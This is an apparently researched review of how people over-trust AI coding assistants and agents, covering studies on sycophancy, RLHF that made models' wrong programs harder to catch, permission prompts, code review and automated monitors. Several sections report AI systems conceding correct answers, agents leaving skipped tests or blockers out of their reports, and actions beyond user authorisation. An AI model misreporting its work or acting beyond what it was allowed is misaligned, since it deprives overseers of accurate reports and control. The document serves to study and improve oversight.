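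The models could evidently express the doubt but left it out when someone asked what to do. A student who asks how to fix a failing test also wants practical advice, although Okumura tested business decisions, not debugging. The request to reconsider named the likely weakness, which made it more specific than "Are you sure?" Caution was the right response in every scenario, so the experiment can't show whether the same request would produce needless doubt about sound conclusions.

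### What explanations do to the wish to check

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations directly. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, half of them wrong. The researchers had prepared the answers with real language models, and varied whether an explanation and links to sources came with them. These are the results without links:

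| | Answer only | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Would ask a follow-up after a right answer | 71.4% | 28.2% |
| Would ask a follow-up after a wrong answer | 65.3% | 27.6% |

Participants often agreed with wrong answers even when those answers came without an explanation, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people could answer unaided. Many participants would have given the same wrong answer on their own.

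Explanations increased people's agreement with right answers more than with wrong ones, which raised overall accuracy slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%. But they also made people much less interested in asking further questions, whether or not the answer was right. People rated the justification almost the same for right and wrong answers (5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale). An assistant that lets people ask questions may therefore also make them feel that they don't need to.

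Explanations sometimes exposed an error. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so part of the difference may come from the questions.

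Links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% when there was no explanation, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Those who opened a link spent about twice as long on the question. When Theta was wrong, they gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and ignored them. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, and most of them still got the question wrong.

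Doubt alone did not help much either. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. The participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge. A programmer who can run the code is in a better position to judge an answer, but a beginner using an unfamiliar library may not be.

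### When an assistant agrees with the user

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It can lead an assistant to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, or to confirm a mistake in the user's question.

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) measured how often models give in when users push back in various ways, using 103,939 replies from eight models to 200 questions. The models almost never gave up well-established facts (1.3%), but they accepted wrong answers to logic puzzles more often when refuting those answers took more clues. Most concessions on hard questions came from models that could not reliably solve them in the first place.

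An assistant's retraction may therefore mean that the problem is too hard for it, in which case the student has reason to doubt both the old answer and the new one. Two of the models were also tested at their maximum reasoning setting, where they generated much more intermediate working before replying. On the hardest puzzles, their concession rates fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. Models that have the time and ability to work out the answer are thus less likely to give way under pressure, at least on puzzles of this kind.

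The share of answers that change, or flip rate, depends on how the user objects, so earlier results should be read with some care. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) separates "Are you sure?" from "I'm certain your answer is not right", and includes a control in which the user only asks again, since an answer can also change by chance. In one of its examples, the model Haiku 4.5 correctly followed a 54-step calculation and then abandoned the right answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines a benchmark whose standard challenge also demanded a concise answer with three exclamation marks, so the disagreement alone may not explain a changed answer.

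A flip rate also has the same weakness as an acceptance rate if it combines good and bad changes. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore counts changes from right to wrong ("regressive") separately from changes from wrong to right ("progressive"). An assistant that always gives in to users would produce many of both, and its progressive changes would help only users who already knew the answer.

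An assistant's tendency to confirm mistakes may be the more serious problem for beginners, because they often include a wrong theory in their questions. *Who's the Leader?* (2025) observed novices debugging machine-learning code with ChatGPT. Those with wrong theories asked misleading questions and spent time on irrelevant advice. Others asked open questions and got so many suggestions that they overlooked the important ones, a problem closer to under-reliance.

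*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested how a chatbot's agreement affected 24 students who were new to machine learning. The students were asked to improve two model-training programs, each with four planted errors. Every student used one chatbot that confirmed misconceptions and another that corrected them. Behind both chatbots, a model with access to the solutions checked the student's messages for misconceptions.

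With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time on unhelpful advice and improved the programs significantly less. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. The students had no obvious reason to suspect the agreeable chatbot, because its errors matched what they already believed.

The experiment deliberately used very different chatbots, so it doesn't show how much harm an ordinary assistant does. It also can't separate the effects of agreement and wrong content, since the agreeable chatbot gave less accurate answers whenever a student had a misconception. Like the spreadsheet shading, that chatbot presented users' own mistakes as advice, but it also gave reasons for them.

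### How training can make wrong programs convincing

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these ratings. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If people overlook an error, a wrong answer can score as well as a right one. Training can then favour answers whose errors are hard to see, although nobody intended this.

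Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with a small model that wrote Python programs for difficult problems. They had no large set of human ratings of programs, so they based the model's reward on how people check programs. People in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever a program passed the two simplest tests available for the problem. The correlation between this reward and people's judgements was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements.

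Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that students accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

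The first row is an over-reliance rate on problems that the model got wrong both times. Overall, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while the share of correct programs hardly changed. Students spent slightly longer on the programs after training and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

Training made the programs' errors harder for students to catch. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. They also had fewer of the obvious errors students looked for, and their more tangled structure made them harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier program for the same problem failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set. The student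 in the example above faces the same difficulty, because starting the count at 1 passes the only available test.

For programming, the reward imitated a hurried human check, although the experiment is sometimes described as showing that human approval makes code more deceptive. Wen and colleagues used real human preferences in a separate experiment on reading comprehension, where the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. When they rewarded the model for correctness instead, its answers became more accurate and its errors misled people far less often. The danger therefore comes from rewarding a check that misses errors, and a thorough set of tests would reduce it.

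The percentages come from small models and only ten judges of programs, so they don't describe current assistants. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it agreed with users too readily, a public example of the general problem, though it involved flattery and agreement rather than faulty code. Bo and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept such behaviour in check. Training can also make models less likely to give in to users. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* found that whether models give in depends largely on how hard a claim is to verify and whether their training included a safeguard against giving in.

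### Is "cognitive surrender" different from automation bias?

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking, as when they use a calculator. They describe automation bias as specific errors of omission and commission, and surrender as a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating and treat the AI's judgement as their own.

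Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven short reasoning puzzles that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and those who received a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. People with the chatbot were also 11.7 percentage points more confident in their answers, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

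The chatbot misled people less often than the 79.8% follow rate suggests. Its wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people without it already got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, so some who followed it would probably have made the same mistake anyway. If consulting the chatbot accounts for the whole drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, it turned right answers into wrong ones on roughly 27% of the puzzles where people consulted it. That is still a large effect, but only about a third of the follow rate.

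In the third experiment, some participants earned a bonus for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they were given, compared with 20.0% for the others. The combination helped, but these participants still followed most of the wrong answers.

The distinction between surrender and offloading is reasonable, but the one between surrender and automation bias is weak. Automation bias is also a tendency, not just a set of errors, and Skitka's definition of commission errors already included people who follow a tool without looking at other evidence. The experiments don't separate surrender from automation bias either. In all three, Shaw and Nave counted a response as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer. That is a commission error, and the share of such responses is an over-reliance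 rate. Someone who thought hard about the rationale and found it convincing would count the same as someone who copied the answer without thinking.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents AI as a third system of thought, as influential in decisions as intuition and deliberation. The experiments show that a chatbot's answers strongly affect people's own, but this can be explained without a new system of thought. "Cognitive surrender" could still be a useful name for one cause of automation bias, if researchers can show that people stop thinking. The idea that users treat the chatbot's answer as their own needs separate evidence. Students in the experiment by Bergh and colleagues considered less than half of the code they had written with ChatGPT to be theirs.

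### Which older findings carry over?

People also make commission errors with conversational assistants, following advice that is wrong. In the flight simulator, wrong directions led people to make errors they could have avoided by checking other instruments. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people did worse with wrong advice from the chatbot than with no advice. In a study of ChatGPT's programming answers, some participants overlooked errors, so people miss them in answers about code too.

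The limits of testing also apply to conversational assistants, as does the problem of advice based on a user's own mistake. Researchers have observed this problem with spreadsheet shading, code suggestions and chatbots.

The argument that chat assistants cause omission errors relies more on analogy. None of the experiments in this section counted the faults that people overlooked because a chat answer didn't mention them. A student who asks about one failing test and receives one cause may well stop looking, like the spreadsheet users who found only the four coloured faults. But those users had more reason to think the remaining cells were correct, because their tool had examined every formula, whereas an answer about one failing test doesn't imply that the rest of the program works.

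Findings about vigilance may not apply to conversational assistants either, because they come from long periods of monitoring, whereas a programmer usually consults an assistant about a particular problem. Users may also respond differently to visible errors. The people who lost trust in a statistical model saw its mistakes as plain numbers, but an assistant can follow a mistake with an apology and a plausible new answer, which might preserve trust that the user ought to lose.

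Even where the same error occurs, it may not occur as often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Students in the flight simulator followed 65% of the wrong directions, but that figure is not an estimate of how often programmers will accept wrong explanations from an assistant.

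## What happens when people only approve what a coding agent has done?

A programmer using a line-completion assistant can read each suggestion before accepting it. A coding agent does much more between the programmer's decisions. If asked to let customers pay in euros, it may propose a plan, edit a dozen files, run commands, fix whatever fails and write a summary. The programmer approves a plan, a command or a whole change, often without reading most of the code. According to Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

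A person can still catch an error at several points:

| Checkpoint | What the person sees | What is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps the agent intends to take | A case that the plan leaves out |
| Permission prompt | One command, before it runs | Effects that the command's text doesn't show |
| Agent's report | A summary of the finished work | Anything the agent skipped or misunderstood |
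| Tests | A pass or a fail | Behaviour that no test covers |
| Code review | The changed lines | Code that should have changed but didn't |

Tests seem the most objective of these, but agents often write them too, so a program and its test can contain the same mistake.

### Approving one command at a time

For a long time, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

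Acceptance rates like these don't show over-trust by themselves. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 999, or 99.9%. A reviewer who approves 97% rejects 30 commands per 1,000 and may still approve the dangerous one.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment that comes closer to measuring over-reliance. The 1,053 professional testers knew only that they had been hired for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, so the over-reliance rate was about 86%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Long runs of harmless prompts may have worn down their attention, as happened to people watching for rare failures in other experiments. But Anthropic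 does not report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

The testers worked in a test environment, so their own projects were not at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with a language model that checks each command. That model blocked 89% of the same commands.

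The approval rate also leaves out every command that ran without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs shell commands (text instructions that control a computer directly).

### Complacency or earned trust?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes the case that users' trust in a coding agent can be earned. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had stopped approving every step and instead intervened when something went wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the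 hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision, because interrupting is the main way to object once a user has turned off the approval prompts. By Claude's own classification, only 32% of the interruptions supplied corrections or missing technical context. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it. These figures show that trust grows with experience, but not that it is calibrated, because they leave out the harmful actions that users failed to stop.

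Reading every prompt carefully may not be worthwhile, since 200 prompts a day at ten seconds each would take 33 minutes. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to be irreversible. A user who approves harmless commands quickly but slows down for a deletion has calibrated trust. The testers' results suggest that many people are complacent and don't slow down.

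The same users can be much more critical of larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some probably just preferred another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often users caught errors, but it is evidence against the idea that people approve whatever an agent proposes. Reviewing a plan requires a judgement about the user's own project, and plans come up far less often than commands.

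### What an agent's report leaves out

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to add refunds to a shop program and make sure the tests pass. One test needs a file of old orders that is missing. The agent skips that test and reports that refunds work and the tests pass. A programmer who doubts this can run the tests again, but the report gives them no reason to look for a skipped test. Leaving the skipped test out of the report has the same effect as leaving a faulty spreadsheet cell uncoloured.

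The agent also writes the summary of its own work, so if it misunderstood the request, the summary will probably describe the wrong result as a success.

Newer models have not eliminated the problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. The accompanying safety document, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section called "Blocker Deception". The tests measured what the models left out, so they don't show how often a user would have noticed.

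Anthropic's automated check receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It leaves out the agent's explanations because Anthropic feared that they could lead it to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something. When the engineers added the agent's messages and tool outputs, the check became worse at recognising actions that went beyond what users had authorised. That result concerns a model, but people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues became much less interested in asking questions once an answer came with an explanation. A programmer who reads the agent's report before the code is in a similar position.

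### Reviewers who start from automated comments

In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) describe code review as the main point of control over AI-written code and name automation bias as one of its open problems. AI now also reviews code, usually by commenting on a change before a person looks at it.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how such comments affect human reviewers. They recruited 29 developers with an average of 11.4 years' programming experience and analysed 72 of their reviews. The programs were short, in Java or Python, and contained planted problems that ranged from misleading documentation to wrong logic. In a third of the reviews, developers had no comments to start from. In another third, they started from comments by ChatGPT (GPT-4). In the rest, they received comments that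 named every planted problem, which the researchers presented as automatically generated. Reviewers could keep, edit or delete the comments and add their own.

| | No comments supplied | ChatGPT's comments | Complete comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems named in the supplied comments (average) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied problems that reviewers kept (average) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the finished review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
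| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Reviewers who received automated comments mostly focused on the lines those comments pointed to. Each review covered about as many lines as before, but different reviewers chose the same ones. A second reviewer would therefore add less if both reviewers start from the same automated comments.

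ChatGPT's comments named 42% of the planted problems on average, and the reviewers added few others. People who find half of the problems alone would have raised the total to about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.5) if they had searched just as thoroughly after reading the comments and if their finds had been independent of ChatGPT's. But people and ChatGPT probably notice some of the same easy problems, so part of the shortfall may come from overlap rather than a narrower search.

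The extra problems in the reviews that started from ChatGPT's comments were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted problems averaged 2.2, while ChatGPT's other points averaged 1.6. A serious fault that ChatGPT missed was a conversion to hexadecimal (base 16) that used base 8 instead.

Neither kind of comment saved a significant amount of time. Even with the complete comments, reviewers had to understand each one and check it against the code. Reviewers with ChatGPT's comments found as many planted problems as those without, so *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) overstates this result when it calls automated comments counterproductive as a starting point. The spreadsheet users with a checking tool, by contrast, worked faster and found fewer faults.

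GPT-4 is now an old model. A current one would miss fewer problems, but better comments would not necessarily reduce maintainers' work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. After adoption, their maintainers went through about 14% more comments per change and reviewed 10% more changes.

### How review changed when output doubled

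In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of finished changes per engineer. The company reached that goal in April 2026, when it labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

The total number of changes had by then grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84% of changes. For every 100 changes at the start, these figures imply roughly the following:

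| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed the change | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. The middle row counts approvals without a comment, some of which may have followed a careful reading. But a reviewer with twice as many changes has less time for each.

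The developers do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. For the same author in the same month, changes with the AI label drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size, and were no less likely to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern elsewhere. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes that used AI, and to 46% for those that didn't. Review appears to have thinned for all code because there is so much more code.

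Open-source projects often have no second person to review a change. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted changes that a person made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

### Faults that stay and changes that nobody reverts

Less review matters because AI coding tools introduce issues, some of which stay in the code. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,600 commits (saved sets of changes) by five AI coding tools in 6,299 public projects. They ran code analysis tools on each file before and after a commit, attributed the new warnings to that commit, and checked whether the same issues were still in the project's latest version. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue, and 22.7% of the issues they tracked were still there.

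That figure covers more than bugs. Of the issues, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't usually make it fail. Correctness issues made up 6.0% and security issues 4.7%. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 14% of the issues were false alarms. A reviewer may also see an unused variable and reasonably leave it, so an issue that remains may not have been overlooked. The other 77.3% aren't proof of careful checking, because an issue can disappear when somebody rewrites the surrounding code for another reason.

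The results include no human-written commits for comparison, so they can't show that AI code ages worse. The AI tools also removed slightly more code smells than they added. But they added more correctness and security issues than they removed, with about 1.5 new security issues for each one they fixed.

The company data look better. He and colleagues found that the share of changes that reverted (undid) an earlier one fell slightly as output doubled. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, but reverted those of another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often.

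Both sets of results can be true at once. An unused variable can stay in a program for years without giving anyone a reason to revert the change. More generally, a revert requires somebody to notice the fault and decide that undoing the change is the best remedy. If q is the share of changes that are faulty, c the share of those faults that review catches, and n the share of the rest that somebody later notices and reverts, then

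revert rate = q(1 − c)n.

The same revert rate can therefore result from very different situations. Three invented cases, each with 1,000 changes, illustrate this:

| | Faulty changes | Caught in review | Faults that get through | Later reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 | 5 |
| Weak review, and people notice fewer faults later | 50 | 10 (20%) | 40 | 5 |
| Weak review, but better code | 25 | 5 (20%) | 20 | 5 |

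The revert rate is 0.5% in every row, although twice as many faults get through in the second row. That row is plausible because people who no longer read the code may also be slower to notice its faults. The third is plausible because the models improved during the study.

Developers can also repair a fault without reverting the change that caused it. At the company, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes addressed old faults or new ones. They checked for follow-up fixes only within 14 days and by the same author, so they would miss a security flaw that emerged a year later. They treat their findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but don't rule out slower damage. The revert rate is therefore a poor substitute for planting known faults and counting how many of them reviewers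 catch.

### Can one model check another?

If people can't keep up, a second model could do the checking. Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did. But a model can also trust other tools' findings too much, as Liu and Gao (2026) found in *Trusting the Tool* when they asked language models to look for security flaws in code.

Liu and Gao used real C and C++ functions, each in a flawed and a repaired version. In a typical repair, a programmer adds a missing check, such as whether a position lies inside a list. The models received the code with notes from a code analysis tool, some of which Liu and Gao had falsified. The falsified notes were either false assurances that the flawed function already contained the missing check or false alarms that the repaired function lacked it. The models could have refuted either kind by reading the code.

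False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations, although true notes themselves barely helped. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and often raised it, because the models searched for the check and found it. The difference between false assurances and false alarms appeared again when Liu and Gao repeated the test with seven new models.

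Students responded similarly to their autograder, accepting most undeserved passes and disputing most undeserved fails. The causes may differ, since a student is pleased to pass and a model has no grade at stake. But in both cases, a reported problem gives the reviewer something to look for, while a report that the code is correct seems to make checking unnecessary.

In an early evaluation, Anthropic's check made a related mistake and let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to tidy up a proposed change did not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

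A second model therefore adds less protection if it sees the first one's verdict. Suppose an agent leaves 20 faults in its work and reports that it found no problems. If a second model reads only the code and catches 80% of them, 4 remain. If reading the report as well makes it catch only 50%, 10 remain, and the programmer now has two favourable verdicts instead of one. Liu and Gao tested notes from an analysis tool on single functions, so applying their result to an agent's report is an inference. Even without the report, two similar models may overlook the same faults.

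Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help, and the instruction that worked best at first failed on new code. Having the model verify each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes were false, worked better. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but a second model gained only half as much, and that gain was not statistically significant. Anyone who uses one model to check another should therefore have it examine the code and the original request before it sees the agent's report, and should verify claims that something is safe at least as carefully as warnings.

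## Which countermeasures reduce over-trust, and what do they cost?

A good remedy makes people accept fewer wrong outputs without making them reject many more right ones. Researchers have tried warning people, giving them a stake in the result, making them think before they see the advice, explaining the advice, and making it easier to check. Many of the larger experiments used mazes, meals or product reviews instead of programs, so to judge whether a remedy would help programmers, we need to know both how well it worked and why.

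### Warnings and training

The most effective warnings required spreadsheet users to acknowledge that their checker missed some faults, but they also led each user to mark about three more correct formulas as faulty.

Training can help if it explains the problem. Skitka taught one group of flight students about omission and commission errors and also told them they must verify every direction. They followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directions, significantly fewer than the 3.31 followed by students who were only told to verify, so the explanation seems to have helped. Skitka counted only errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained students also ignored more of the correct directions.

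There is only poor evidence that letting people see the tool fail is more convincing than telling them it can. In the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who started with three wrong figures judged the later ones no differently. Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, tested this approach in programming with 11 students. The assistant planted errors in its own code, and the students had to find and fix them, with hints, before they could use the code. Their frustration averaged 73 out of 100, compared with 47 for students who received correct code straight away, and six of the 11 said the errors had confused them. They were still learning the ideas in the code, so they probably had trouble telling a planted error from something they didn't understand. The researchers did not test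 whether the practice helped students catch errors later.

### Accountability and incentives

People are accountable when they expect to have to justify their work to someone. In the rule for when checking is worthwhile, accountability raises the loss L for the person deciding whether to check, even if a colleague would have to deal with the error.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found less automation bias among students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result from an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among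 accountable students.

Unlike the student experiments, *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) found no significant effect from imposing accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights. Pilots who said they already felt accountable did better, but they may simply have been more careful people. Most professionals probably feel some responsibility for their work already, so a formal reminder may add little. If that is also true of developers, requiring one more signature on AI-written code would achieve less than the student experiments suggest.

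Paying people for correct answers can also reduce over-trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) asked 114 people to find the right exit from large mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Each person earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was higher. Shaw and Nave also found an improvement when they combined a bonus for each right answer with immediate feedback, but Beck and colleagues found none when they offered a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants. Most people have little to gain from a prize for the top tenth, whereas a bonus for every right answer rewards them for checking each one. The regression penalty for autograder submissions also applied to each careless action.

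None of these experiments with accountability or bonuses involved programming.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists or pause to consider another diagnosis. It also warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort, reduce performance or lower trust.

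Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions and analysed results from 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, give their own answer or wait 30 seconds.

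| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answer on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups still did much worse than people without an AI. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people answer first over making them wait.

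Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions. On those, the averages imply that people answered about 67% correctly with forcing, compared with 72% when they saw the advice at once. Some people presumably rejected correct advice, and some of those who had to press a button to request advice may never have done so.

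This loss matters more with a more reliable AI. If people responded to such an AI in the same way, the gain and the loss would cancel out when the AI was right about 79% of the time. If it was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. These estimates are rough, because a five-point difference between the averages could be partly chance. They still suggest a reliable coding assistant should not make users stop and think about every suggestion. Forcing makes more sense for a few decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to delete data.

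People rated the systems with forcing as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They did not find the task significantly more difficult or like the systems significantly less.

### Making students work for generated code

Kazemitabaar and colleagues adapted cognitive forcing for students who generate code while taking a data structures course. In "Lead-and-Reveal", the assistant asks what the next step should do and shows each line of code only after the student has answered. In "Trace-and-Predict", it shows the code first and asks the student to predict the values of variables as the code runs.

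In their first experiment, 82 students each used one of eight approaches for four tasks, then wrote two programs without AI. Those who had used Lead-and-Reveal scored an average of 58%, compared with 32% for those who had received the code immediately. With only 10 or 11 students per group, the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 42 students each tried three approaches:

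| | Code at once | Lead-and-Reveal | Trace-and-Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score afterwards, without AI | 57.6% | 55.0% | 64.3% |
| Average minutes on the task | 7.8 | 14.3 | 20.9 |
| Correlation between confidence and score | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

The scores again did not differ significantly, and Lead-and-Reveal, which had the highest average in the first experiment, now had the lowest. Kazemitabaar and colleagues recommend it mainly because students' confidence matched their scores better. That is weak support, since a correlation of 0.26 isn't much higher than 0.16. The p-value of 0.017 is also consistent with treating 84 scores, two per student, as independent. With 42 independent results, a correlation of this size would not be significant.

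The assistant's code was always correct in these comparisons, so they can't show whether either approach reduces over-reliance. Trace-and-Predict may also lead students to run the code less. In the first experiment, students who received the code at once ran it an average of 3.9 times, compared with 0.6 times for those who had used Trace-and-Predict. The researchers suggest that the second group ran it less because they had already seen it run. But if the code had been wrong in a case the exercise didn't cover, those students would have had fewer chances to notice.

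### Writing a hint before seeing the AI's

*Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the AI did make mistakes. The researchers ran it with GPT-4 in 2023, with 97 students in an online graduate course on working with data. In two different weeks, each student compared a correct program with a faulty one and wrote a hint to help someone fix the faulty one. Some students worked alone, and others could open a GPT-4 hint whenever they liked. A third group had to write their own hint first, then read GPT-4's and revise theirs.

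| | Alone | AI's hint on request | Own hint first, then the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints that identified none of the mistakes | 45% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Median minutes, first week | 11.1 | 11.6 | 27.7 |
| Median minutes, second week | 10.1 | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| Average score on a later test, out of 10 | 5.70 | 4.75 | 5.67 |

Students who wrote their own hint before seeing GPT-4's ended up with significantly better hints than students who worked without AI help. Their hints were not significantly different in quality from those of students who could see GPT-4's hint at any time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that AI help improved the hints than that delaying the help did.

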